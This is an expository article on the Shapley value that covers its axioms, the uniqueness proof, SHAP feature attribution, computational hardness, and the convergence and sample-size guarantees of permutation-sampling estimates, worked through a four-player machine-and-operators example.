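# Sampling Shapley values: do the estimates converge to the fair-credit values?

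## What is the Shapley value, and which rules define it?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the worth of a joint result among the parties that produced it. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 and published the standard account in 1953. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together and how their members might share the proceeds. Economists apply it to profits and costs, and political scientists to voting power. Machine-learning researchers use it to divide a model's prediction among its inputs, or a model's accuracy among the examples that trained it. Much of its standing comes from a theorem that no other rule satisfies a certain set of four fairness conditions, or axioms. Each extra party roughly doubles the exact calculation, so most users estimate the value by sampling.

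### Games and marginal contributions

A game here consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number, called the worth, to every coalition. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set ∅ and the full set N. The players need not be people, and the definition includes no moves or strategies. When player i joins a coalition S that does not already include i, the worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S.

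Suppose A owns a machine, B and C both know how to run it, D knows nothing about it, and a customer will pay 6 for a job done on it. Then v(S) = 6 if S contains A and at least one of B and C, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. How much B adds depends on who is already there. B adds 6 to {A}, but nothing to {A, C}, since C can already do the job, and nothing to {C}, since C has no machine.

Shapley's answer amounts to letting the players arrive one at a time, paying each of them the marginal contribution they make on arrival, and averaging over all possible orders of arrival. A, B and C can arrive in six orders:

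| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

D can take any of four positions in each of these orders, which makes 24 orders in all. D adds nothing to the worth whenever it arrives and doesn't change anyone else's contribution, so the other players' averages stay the same. The exact Shapley values are 4 for A, 1 each for B and C, and 0 for D.

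Write φ_i for the Shapley value of player i, π for an order of arrival, and P_i(π) for the set of players who arrive before i in that order. Then

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(P_i(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(π)) ],

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the same thing in words: the value measures a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

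Many orders place the same players ahead of i, and grouping them gives a second formula. If the players ahead of i are exactly the coalition S, they can have arrived in |S|! different orders, and the players still to come can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 has the same total weight, 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With four players, a coalition of size 0 or 3 has weight 1/4, and a coalition of size 1 or 2 has weight 1/12, because there are three of each size. A contributes 6 to every coalition that includes B or C. Five of these have weight 1/12 and the sixth, {B, C, D}, has weight 1/4. The weights total 2/3, so A's Shapley value is 2/3 of 6, or 4. B contributes 6 only to {A} and {A, D}, whose weights total 1/6, so its Shapley value is 1.

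### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is one way to settle the matter, and it is easy to think of others. Shapley argued for his by writing down conditions that a fair rule ought to meet. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list the four now in common use:

- Efficiency: the credits of all players sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get equal credit.
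- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of two games, av + bw, are the same weighted sum of the credits for v and the credits for w.
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then i gets zero.

Game theorists usually set v(∅) = 0, so efficiency means that the credits sum to v(N). Shapley originally listed three axioms, because his carrier axiom covered both efficiency and null players.

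Linearity looks the least like a fairness rule. Rozemberczki and colleagues motivate it with a classifier and two sets of test data. If features get credit for the classifier's performance on each set, a feature's two credits should add up to its credit on the pooled data. Otherwise its share would depend on how the tester split the data.

The average over all orders meets the four conditions. Within a single order, each marginal contribution starts from the worth where the previous one ended, so they add up to v(N) − v(∅), and averaging over orders keeps that total. Swapping two symmetric players in every order gives the same full list of orders, so their averages are equal. A marginal contribution is a difference between two worths, so it is linear in v, and so is the average. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero, so their average is zero.

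The word "dummy" has two meanings in the literature. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses it for a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero, but its list of axioms uses it for a feature whose marginal contribution is always the same amount, which need not be zero. Airiau's lecture slides, *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, use only the wider sense. Using two names is safer. A null player never changes the worth and must get zero. A dummy player always adds the same amount and must get that amount. If D always added 2 of their own money, whatever the others did, D would be a dummy player but not a null player, and would get 2, while A, B and C kept their 4, 1 and 1. This needs no fifth axiom, because the new game is the sum of the old one, where D is null, and a game in which D alone produces 2, so linearity and the other axioms already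 fix the result.

### Why only one rule fits

The proof that no other rule satisfies the four axioms uses a family of simple games. In the unanimity game on a non-empty set of players T, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null, so they get zero. Any two members of T are symmetric, so they get equal credit. By efficiency, the credits sum to 1. Each member of T must therefore get 1/|T|.

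Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games. To find the weights, start with the smallest coalitions and work upwards, giving each T the weight

c_T = v(T) − (the sum of c_R over all non-empty proper subsets R of T).

The number c_T is the part of T's worth that its smaller subsets do not account for. By linearity, player i's credit must be the sum of c_T/|T| over all sets T that contain i. (If v(∅) is not zero, we first subtract it from every worth. This changes nobody's credit, because a constant game has only null players.) Any rule that obeys the axioms must give this sum, and the average over orders obeys them, so it equals the sum.

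For the machine and its operators, the weights are 6 on {A, B}, 6 on {A, C}, −6 on {A, B, C}, and zero on every other set. The negative weight cancels a double count, since the job pays only once even if both operators are present. Splitting each weight equally among the members of its set gives A 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 and gives B and C 3 − 2 = 1 each. D gets 0 because it belongs to none of the three sets.

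All four axioms are necessary for this, as the same game shows. An equal split gives everyone 1.5, including D, which breaks the null-player axiom. Paying players their marginal contributions in one fixed order, say A, B, C, D, gives B all 6 and C nothing, though the two are interchangeable. The Banzhaf value averages each player's marginal contributions with equal weight on all eight coalitions that the player could join. It gives A 4.5 and B and C 1.5 each, a total of 7.5 for a job that pays 6. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of rule as a semivalue, a weighted average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size. The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

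Without linearity, the remaining axioms allow any division in which B and C get b each, A gets 6 − 2b, and D gets zero. *Computational Complexity of Weighted Threshold Games*, by Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, uses essentially the same game, without D, to show that the Shapley value can differ from another rule, the nucleolus. A coalition's grievance is its worth minus what its members receive, and the nucleolus is the division that makes the largest grievance as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Here it gives everything to A, so b = 0. One argument for this division is that under the Shapley value A and B together receive 5, although they could earn 6 on their own. The Shapley value is therefore not the only defensible rule, even though it is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*,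 cite a 1981 survey that listed at least ten notions of fair division.

### Turning a prediction into a game

To explain a single prediction, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, treat the model's input features as the players and the prediction as the game. This application is usually called SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. The worth v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide how to represent the absent features.

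*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three conventions for absent features. Baseline SHAP replaces them with fixed reference values. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a zero vector, a word from outside the vocabulary, or the feature's average in the training data. Interventional SHAP draws the absent features at random from a data distribution, regardless of the values of the present features, and averages the model's output. Conditional SHAP also averages the output, but only over cases that match the given input on every feature in S.

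The choice can change the answer a good deal. Suppose a model takes two features, outputs the first and ignores the second. In the data the two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time, and the prediction to explain is the one for (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0. Interventional SHAP gives them 1/2 and 0. Conditional SHAP gives 1/4 to each, because knowing the second feature reveals the first, so the second is not a null player in that game even though the model never uses it.

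All of these are exact Shapley values, and each satisfies all four axioms for its own game. Their totals also differ. Under the two averaging conventions, the credits sum to the prediction minus the model's average output, here 1 − 1/2. Under the baseline convention, they sum to the prediction minus the output at the baseline.

The players can also be training examples. The worth of a coalition is then the test performance of a model trained only on the examples in that coalition.

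### What exact values cost

Both formulas require the worth of every coalition, and n players form 2^n coalitions. The n! orders far outnumber the coalitions, but they pass through the same ones repeatedly, so each coalition needs only one evaluation, which can be reused for every player. Four players need 16 evaluations, 20 need about a million, and 30 need about a billion. Liu and colleagues point out that when the players are training examples, a single evaluation can mean retraining the model.

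The structure of some games makes the Shapley value simple to compute. Deng and Papadimitriou consider cities that share the income of a highway network, where a coalition is worth the total income of the roads between its members. Each road is a unanimity game on the two cities it connects, multiplied by its income, so each city's Shapley value is half the total income of the roads that touch it.

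Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete for weighted majority games, in which a coalition wins if its members hold more than half of the total voting weight. This puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check, and no known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. Their proof turns the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly half the total into the problem of computing one player's Shapley value. Each number becomes a voter's weight, and one more voter is added with weight 1. The extra voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one if and only if the others in it hold exactly half of the original total. The proof uses lists in which all such subsets have the same size, so each contributes equally to the extra voter's Shapley value, and the count can be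 calculated from that value.

Elkind and colleagues add that in games of this kind it is NP-hard even to tell whether a player's value is zero. Approximating that value to within a constant factor is also intractable, unless P = NP. The approximation result concerns relative error, so it does not rule out estimates within a fixed distance of the true value.

Shapley values that explain a model's predictions can also be hard to compute. For independent features, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from efficiency, because the credits sum to the prediction minus that average, so anyone who has the credits can work out the average. For the converse, they recover the credits from the model's average outputs under a series of altered feature probabilities. The average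 is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but not for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, whose SHAP values are #P-hard to compute. The difficulty also depends on the masking convention. Marzouk and colleagues found that for decision trees, baseline and interventional values take polynomial time even when the features depend on one another, while conditional values are NP-hard when the distribution is that of an actual data set. For neural networks, they proved hardness results even for baseline SHAP, the simplest of the three.

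These are worst-case results, and exact values may be easier to compute for a particular network. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, group the coalitions by which features they must include or exclude, compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the worths within each group, and split groups until the bounds on the Shapley values meet. On tabular data, plain enumeration ran out of memory beyond 2^20 coalitions, while their method reached exact values at 2^25. It also handled an image of a handwritten digit cut into 64 patches in 34 seconds, because the network's output was constant across large blocks of coalitions. But it could not produce tight bounds on three data sets with fewer than 60 features. Without such regularities, 64 players require about 1.8 × 10^19 evaluations, which would take about 585,000 years at a million per second.

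## Why does averaging over random orders converge to it?

The Shapley value is an average over all n! orders of arrival, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it, just as a poll gives an estimate for a whole electorate. This method is called permutation sampling, and it only requires a way to evaluate v for any coalition. With enough orders, the estimates come as close to the exact values as desired, though the number of orders needed depends on the game.

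### One walk through each order

To estimate the values of all n players from m orders:

1. Set a running total to zero for each player.
2. Draw an order of arrival at random, with all n! orders equally likely, regardless of earlier draws.
3. Evaluate v(∅). Let the players arrive one at a time in that order, evaluate the coalition after each arrival, and add the change in worth to the total of the player who has just arrived.
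4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders in all, then divide each total by m.

If π_1, …, π_m are the sampled orders, the estimate is

φ̂_i = (1/m) · Σ_{j=1}^{m} [ v(P_i(π_j) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(π_j)) ].

One walk gives a marginal contribution for every player. The worth after one arrival is also the worth before the next, so a program only has to keep the last number, as in the pseudocode of *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), and a walk takes n + 1 evaluations. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, note that this is about half as many as the naive approach, which evaluates two coalitions afresh for each player. Every walk uses v(∅) and v(N), so storing them reduces each later walk to n − 1 evaluations.

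Here are three draws for the machine owner A, the operators B and C, and the bystander D, whose exact values are 4, 1, 1 and 0:

| Order drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, D, C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, D, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates for A and D are already right, though A's is right by luck. B's estimate is too high and C's is too low because A arrived before both operators only once, and B happened to come next.

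### From the Electoral College to any game

Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random orders in 1960, in RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV*, to study the US Electoral College as a game. The players are the states, each casting its votes as a block, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. As the states join one at a time in any order, exactly one of them, the pivot, turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A state's estimated Shapley value is the share of sampled orders in which it is the pivot.

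Mann and Shapley also tried more elaborate ways of drawing the orders. Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, describe the one that worked well, a "cycling scheme". It singles out one player, puts the others in a random order, rotates that order through all its n − 1 starting points, and inserts the chosen player at each of the n positions in every rotation. With five players, one random draw yields 20 orders. The estimate is still right on average because each order, taken alone, is uniformly random.

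Two years later, *Values of Large Games, VI* (Mann and Shapley, 1962) provided a check on the sampling with a way to calculate the values exactly for a 51-player game. Both the exact and the sampled values showed that the system favours the larger states, though the bias is modest. In the exact values that Matsui and Matsui print for the 1990s, the largest state has 10.0% of the electoral votes and 10.8% of the power, while a state with three votes has 0.56% of the votes and 0.54% of the power.

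For decades the method was used mostly for voting games and a few other special classes of games. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, presented it for cooperative games in general, and for any semivalue. The lecture slides *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games* describe their procedure as drawing orders with replacement, so the same order can come up twice. With 20 players this hardly ever happens, because there are 2.4 × 10^18 orders. The estimator is still in use. *MeClear* (2026) applies it to the items in the memory of agents built on large language models.

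### Why the average settles on the right number

Let X_i be player i's marginal contribution in one random order. All orders are equally likely, so the expected value of X_i is φ_i. *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019) describes the Shapley value as an expected value over a finite but large probability space. The estimate φ̂_i averages m draws of X_i and has the same expected value, so it is unbiased for every m, including m = 1. An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate, since a single order gives A either 0 or 6, never its Shapley value of 4.

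A game has 2^n coalitions, each with a finite worth, so the marginal contributions are bounded and X_i has a finite variance σ_i². The orders are drawn independently, so the average of m draws has variance σ_i²/m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The chance that φ̂_i differs from φ_i by more than any fixed amount therefore also shrinks to zero, so the estimate is consistent. This is the law of large numbers, and it holds even if v isn't smooth or adding a player lowers the worth.

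This argument still holds when each random order is used for all players. Sharing orders makes the players' estimates dependent on each other, since any order that credits B with 6 credits C with 0. But the law of large numbers applies to each player separately and only requires the orders to be independent of one another.

*Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* defines σ_i² as a player's "Shapley uncertainty", the variance of the player's marginal contribution to a randomly chosen coalition. In the example, A contributes 6 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 36 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 8. B and C each contribute 6 with probability 1/6 and otherwise 0, so each has variance 36 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 5. D's variance is 0, so its estimate is exact after the first sampled order.

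By the central limit theorem, the error φ̂_i − φ_i is approximately normal for large m, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_i/√m. For A, the standard deviation is 0.28 after 100 orders and 0.028 after 10,000. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many orders.

### How many orders guarantee a given accuracy?

Castro, Gómez and Tejada used a confidence interval from the central limit theorem to find the number of orders, m, that puts the estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, m = 1.96² · σ_i²/ε². With ε = 0.1, estimating player A's value takes about 3,100 orders.

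Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, objected that the theorem describes only the limit. At any finite m, the true distribution of the error differs from the normal curve, and the 2009 analysis ignores this difference. They argued that nobody can quantify the difference without knowing how the marginal contributions are distributed, so the interval is not a guarantee.

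The usual 95% confidence interval can miss the true value much more than 5% of the time. In the unanimity game on all of 1,000 players, a player contributes 1 by arriving last and 0 otherwise, so every player's Shapley value is 0.001. In 1,000 random orders, a given player has a 37% chance of never arriving last. The estimate and the sample variance are then both 0, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true value. Even with the exact variance, the interval covers the true value only 92% of the time.

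The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the gap between the true distribution and the normal one. Maleki and colleagues set it aside because of its strong assumptions, but this objection is weak for A. The main assumption, a finite third moment, always holds in a finite game. The practical obstacle is that the bound depends on moments the user seldom knows. For A they are known, and the theorem puts the chance of an error above 0.1 after 3,100 orders at no more than about 7%. The exact binomial figure is 5.1%.

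To get guarantees that hold at every m, Maleki and colleagues turned to two older inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance. The chance that an average of m draws misses its expected value by ε or more is at most σ_i²/(mε²), so it is enough to take

m ≥ σ_i² / (δε²).

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range r_i, the gap between the player's largest and smallest possible marginal contributions. The chance of a miss is at most 2·exp(−2mε²/r_i²), and setting this equal to δ gives

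m ≥ r_i² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

(Their paper describes the resulting error as being of order r/m. Solving the formula for ε gives r/√m, the same rate in m as the central limit theorem.)

Hoeffding's formula usually requires fewer orders when δ is small, because 1/δ grows much faster than ln(2/δ) as δ shrinks. Chebyshev's requires fewer when a player rarely contributes anything. In the 1,000-player unanimity game, the variance is about 0.001 and the range is 1, so Chebyshev's formula requires about 90 times fewer orders at 95% confidence.

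Both formulas concern one player. Maleki and colleagues observe that reusing each order for all players leaves the bound intact, so the number of orders needed is the largest that any one player requires. That makes each estimate reliable taken singly, but the chance that at least one of them is off can be greater than δ. The remedy is a union bound: the probability that something goes wrong somewhere is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Allowing each player a failure probability of δ/n turns Hoeffding's formula into

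m ≥ r² · ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²),

where r is now the largest of the players' ranges. *Monte Carlo Methods for the Shapley–Shubik Power Index* (2022) proves this for voting games, where r = 1. For Chebyshev's inequality, the union bound replaces σ_i² with the sum of all the variances.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and r = 6, the example comes out as follows:

| Method | What it uses | Orders for A alone | Orders for all four players |
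|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | variances | 16,000 | 36,000 |
| Hoeffding | range | 6,640 | 9,136 |
| Normal approximation | variances | 3,074 | about 3,600 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives 9,100 orders for all four players, about three times the 3,100 that the normal approximation gives for A alone. Covering four players instead of one accounts for a factor of 1.4. Another factor of 1.1 comes from using only the range, since numbers between 0 and 6 can have a variance of up to 9, while A's variance is 8. The remaining factor of 1.9 arises because the guarantee holds for every distribution on that range and at every m, using an exponential bound that lies well above the actual tail of a normal curve.

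With four players, it is more practical to compute the exact values with 16 evaluations than to sample 9,136 orders. But the required number of orders grows only logarithmically with the number of players if the range stays at 6. For 20 players, sampling needs about 12,000 orders, or 250,000 evaluations, while the exact values need about a million evaluations. For 100 players, sampling needs about 15,000 orders, or 1.5 million evaluations, while the exact values need about 10^30.

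Accuracy here is measured as an absolute distance, so the same error is proportionally larger for small values. In a voting game with 51 states, about 38,000 random orders keep every error below 0.01 with 95% confidence. That limit is a tenth of the largest state's value and nearly twice the smallest state's value.

Maleki and colleagues point out that in an arbitrary game there is no information from which to bound the error, so some limit on the variance or the range is needed. One coalition of enormous worth can change a Shapley value greatly without ever appearing in the sample. The estimates still converge in such a game, but nobody can tell from the sample alone how close they are to the true values.

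Often we know limits only on the worths. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) assumes that every worth lies between −B and B, so every marginal contribution lies between −2B and 2B. In the example, the worths lie between 0 and 6. Without knowing that extra players never reduce the worth, we would have to allow for marginal contributions from −6 to 6. That doubles the range and quadruples the number of orders needed, to about 36,500.

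Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, treat N training examples as the players and give a sample size of

m = (2r²N/ε²) · ln(2N/δ),

where r is the range of the worths. It follows from the same inequality. They measure the error as a single distance, the square root of the sum of all N squared errors. To keep this below ε, it is enough to keep each player's error below ε/√N, which multiplies the number of orders by N, and the marginal contributions have a range of up to 2r. Substituting both into the union-bound formula gives theirs. Each order takes N evaluations, so the total grows as N² log N.

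For 1,000 training examples, with test accuracy between 0 and 1 as the worth, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 2.1 million orders and 2.1 billion evaluations. Each evaluation requires retraining the model, unless it can be updated one example at a time. Even then, the estimates are not very precise, because an overall distance of 0.1 allows a typical error of 0.003 per example, while the 1,000 values add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.001. Jia and colleagues use permutation sampling only as a baseline for methods that need less computation.

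### One sample for all games

So far the game has been fixed and the orders random. The convergence can also be stated without mentioning any particular game. An order affects player i's estimate only through the set of players who arrive before i. Write p_i(S) for the probability that this set is exactly S, which is the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! from the coalition formula, and p̂_i(S) for the share of the m sampled orders in which it was S. Then

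φ̂_i − φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ p̂_i(S) − p_i(S) ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket depends only on the orders, and the second only on the game. There are finitely many possible predecessor sets, 2^(n−1), and by the law of large numbers the observed frequency of each approaches its true probability. Once all the frequencies are close to their probabilities, the estimate is close to the Shapley value for every game whose marginal contributions lie within a given range. So, with probability 1, the estimates from a single infinite sequence of random orders converge to the Shapley values for all games at once.

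The total variation distance, half the sum of |p̂_i(S) − p_i(S)| over all S, is the natural measure of how close the frequencies are to the probabilities. If the marginal contributions have range r, the error is at most r times this distance, and some game always attains this bound. In one such game, every coalition without i is worth 0, and S ∪ {i} is worth r if S came up more often than expected and 0 otherwise, so all the deviations push the estimate in the same direction. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) also uses this distance because it determines how well a sample estimates the means of all bounded functions simultaneously.

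The frequency of every predecessor set has to be right, and there are many such sets. *Monte Carlo Methods for the Shapley–Shubik Power Index* proves the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality in an appendix. For d possible outcomes, the inequality bounds the probability that the total variation distance reaches ε by 2^d · exp(−2mε²). The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 2^d sets of outcomes and adds up the resulting bounds. Here the outcomes are predecessor sets, so d = 2^(n−1).

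With four players, d is 8, and 15,400 random orders are enough to estimate one player's value to within 0.1 in all games of range 6 at once, with 95% confidence. For a single game, 6,640 orders are enough. With 20 players, d is 524,288 and the bound for all games rises to 654 million orders, while the bound for a single game stays at 6,640.

A sharper inequality would not make the guarantee practical. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, report that on the order of d/ε² samples are enough for d outcomes, and necessary in the worst case. They also show that for uneven distributions the square of Σ√p, the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, can replace d. The distribution of predecessor sets is uneven, since the empty set alone has probability 1/n, but for 20 players this square is still about 282,000, a little over half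 of d.

A sample of 12,000 orders is enough to estimate the values of all 20 players in one game, but it can include at most 12,000 of a player's 524,288 possible predecessor sets. Even if these are the most likely sets, the remaining ones have a combined probability of 49%. So for any sample of this size, there is a game of range 6 in which the player's estimate is wrong by nearly 3.

This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a game chosen before anyone draws the orders. The bad game is tailored to the sample, and a fresh sample would almost certainly estimate it well. The stronger guarantee is needed only if the choice of game may depend on the orders already drawn. For a long list of games fixed in advance, another union bound is enough. If someone reuses the same orders to explain a million predictions, each a game with 20 players and range 6, they need about 37,000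 orders to keep all 20 million errors below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

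## Which rules does a finite sample of orders keep, and which does it break?

Estimates from permutation sampling have random errors, but they satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom exactly, even with a single order (m = 1), as long as all players and games share the same sample of orders. They break only symmetry. This is unavoidable under the uniqueness theorem, because only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, and a method that differs from it but keeps the other three must break symmetry. Other ways of drawing the orders also break efficiency or linearity, and they don't restore symmetry.

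### Three axioms that hold at any sample size

The marginal contributions in any single order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the average over any m orders has the same total:

Σ_i φ̂_i = v(N) − v(∅).

The three draws in the previous section gave A, B, C and D estimates of 4, 2, 0 and 0, which add up to the 6 that the job pays. Estimates from any sample of orders add up to this total, as the exact Shapley values do, so the errors always sum to zero. In those three draws, B's estimate was 1 too high and C's was 1 too low.

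Null players get exactly zero, and a dummy player who always adds 2 gets exactly 2, because each one's marginal contribution is the same in every order. However, an estimate of zero does not prove that a player is null. C also got zero in the three draws, although C's Shapley value is 1. Some estimators that sample coalitions instead of orders give null players credit.

Linearity depends on shared draws. If the same orders serve the games v, w and av + bw, then

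φ̂_i(av + bw) = a·φ̂_i(v) + b·φ̂_i(w),

because marginal contributions are linear in the game. A random forest, for example, predicts the average of what its trees predict. With the same orders for every tree, the estimated credits for the forest are exactly the average of the estimated credits for the trees, however few orders there are.

All three results assume that a coalition has the same worth each time someone evaluates it.

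### Why symmetry has to fail

A single order can give B all 6 and C nothing. Only the average over all orders makes their credit equal. For an index that includes the Shapley value as a special case, Dhamdhere and colleagues likewise prove efficiency by fixing one order, but get symmetry from the average over all orders.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, observed in practice that two identical training examples can get different estimates, and so different prices if somebody uses the values to price data.

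Averaging the same orders in a cleverer way would not help. Suppose we fix the three sampled orders and use them to divide credit in every four-player game. This gives a non-random rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. If it also satisfied symmetry, it would be the Shapley value. So if a sample of orders gives a wrong estimate in even one game, it breaks symmetry in some game.

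The sample may break symmetry in a different game from the one with the error. Suppose the sample consists of the two orders A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. In the machine game, the estimates are 0 for A, 3 each for B and C, and 0 for D. B and C get equal credit, the total is 6, and the null player D gets nothing, yet A's estimate is off by 4. Symmetry breaks in the unanimity game on {A, B}, where A and B are interchangeable but B gets all the credit because A arrives first in both orders.

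Unanimity games always reveal the problem. In the unanimity game on a set T, the last member of T to arrive gets the whole worth of 1, so player i's estimate is the share of sampled orders in which i is the last member of T to arrive. Call this share q_i(T). Its exact counterpart is 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games with weights c_T, so by linearity

φ̂_i − φ_i = Σ_{T ∋ i} c_T · [ q_i(T) − 1/|T| ].

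The machine game has three non-zero weights. For the three draws C, D, A, B; B, A, D, C; and A, D, B, C, the shares are:

| Set T | Weight c_T | A last | B last | C last | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1/2 |
| {A, C} | 6 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| {A, B, C} | −6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Estimate | | 4 | 2 | 0 | |

All three sets have unequal shares. A loses 1 on each pair and gains 2 on the set of three, so A's estimate is right only because these errors cancel.

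A sample of m orders can satisfy symmetry in every game only if, for every group of players T, each member comes last among the group in exactly m/|T| of the orders. So m must be divisible by every whole number from 1 to n, the number of players. With four players, the smallest such m is 12, and the 12 orders that can be reached from A, B, C, D by an even number of swaps are enough. With 20 players, m must be at least 232,792,560. Any smaller sample, random or hand-picked, breaks symmetry in some game.

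### Random-order values

Game theorists have studied rules of this kind, which give each player their expected marginal contribution when the order is drawn from any chosen probability distribution p over the n! orders. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, call these random-order values. The Shapley value is the case in which all orders are equally likely.

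The theorem behind this comes from the game theorist Robert Weber, who examined in *Probabilistic values for games* (1988) how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the set of possible rules. As Lee and colleagues present his result, a rule satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and monotonicity if and only if it is a random-order value. Monotonicity here means that no player gets negative credit in a game where adding players never lowers the worth.

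A sample of m orders defines a distribution over orders, in which an order that came up k times has probability k/m. The estimates are exactly the random-order value for this distribution, so they are monotonic. As m grows, the distribution approaches the uniform one, and the estimates approach the Shapley value.

*Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) derives the same family using the Krein–Milman theorem, which rebuilds a convex set from its corners. Each corner here is a rule that uses a single order. Estimates from one sampled order are therefore at a corner, and each additional order averages in another corner. The Shapley value is the only rule in this set that satisfies symmetry.

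Some researchers give up symmetry on purpose. Lee and colleagues object that it gives someone who copies a contribution as much credit as its originator. Suppose C learned to run the machine by copying B. One remedy is to allow only orders in which B precedes C, all equally likely. The credits are then 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, the same as in the three random draws. Here the credits follow from a decision about how to treat B and C, whereas the random draws produced them by chance, and another three draws could just as well have favoured C.

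A sample can also keep symmetry and lose efficiency. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) contrasts random-order values, which are efficient, with semivalues, which are symmetric, and notes that the Shapley value is both. To get a semivalue from a sample, we could draw coalition sizes at random and, for each size drawn, average a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of that size. If we drew sizes 1 and 2, A would get 5, B and C would get 2 each, and D would get 0. B and C get equal credit, but the total is 9 for a job that pays 6. This method also takes a lot of computation, since with 20 players each player can join 92,378 coalitions of size 10.

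*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) distinguishes a stronger form of symmetry, called anonymity, which requires that if the players exchange names, their credits move with them. *Symmetries of Quasi-Values* (2012) uses this form as the symmetry axiom and describes it as an expression of equity among the players. Anonymity applies even to games in which no two players are alike. A fixed sample of orders breaks it too. If a user swaps two columns of a data set and reruns the program with the same random seed, the same orders refer to different features, and the estimates can change.

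Before the draw, however, all orders are equally likely, so swapping two players' names doesn't change the probability of any result. B's and C's estimates therefore have the same distribution and the same mean, and only the values computed from the sample differ.

### What other designs give up

So far, each order has been used for every player. The alternative is to draw separate orders for each player and evaluate only that player's marginal contribution in each. The estimates then need not add up to v(N) − v(∅), because they come from different orders. In the example, their sum has a variance of (8 + 5 + 5)/m, which gives a standard deviation of 0.42 at m = 100.

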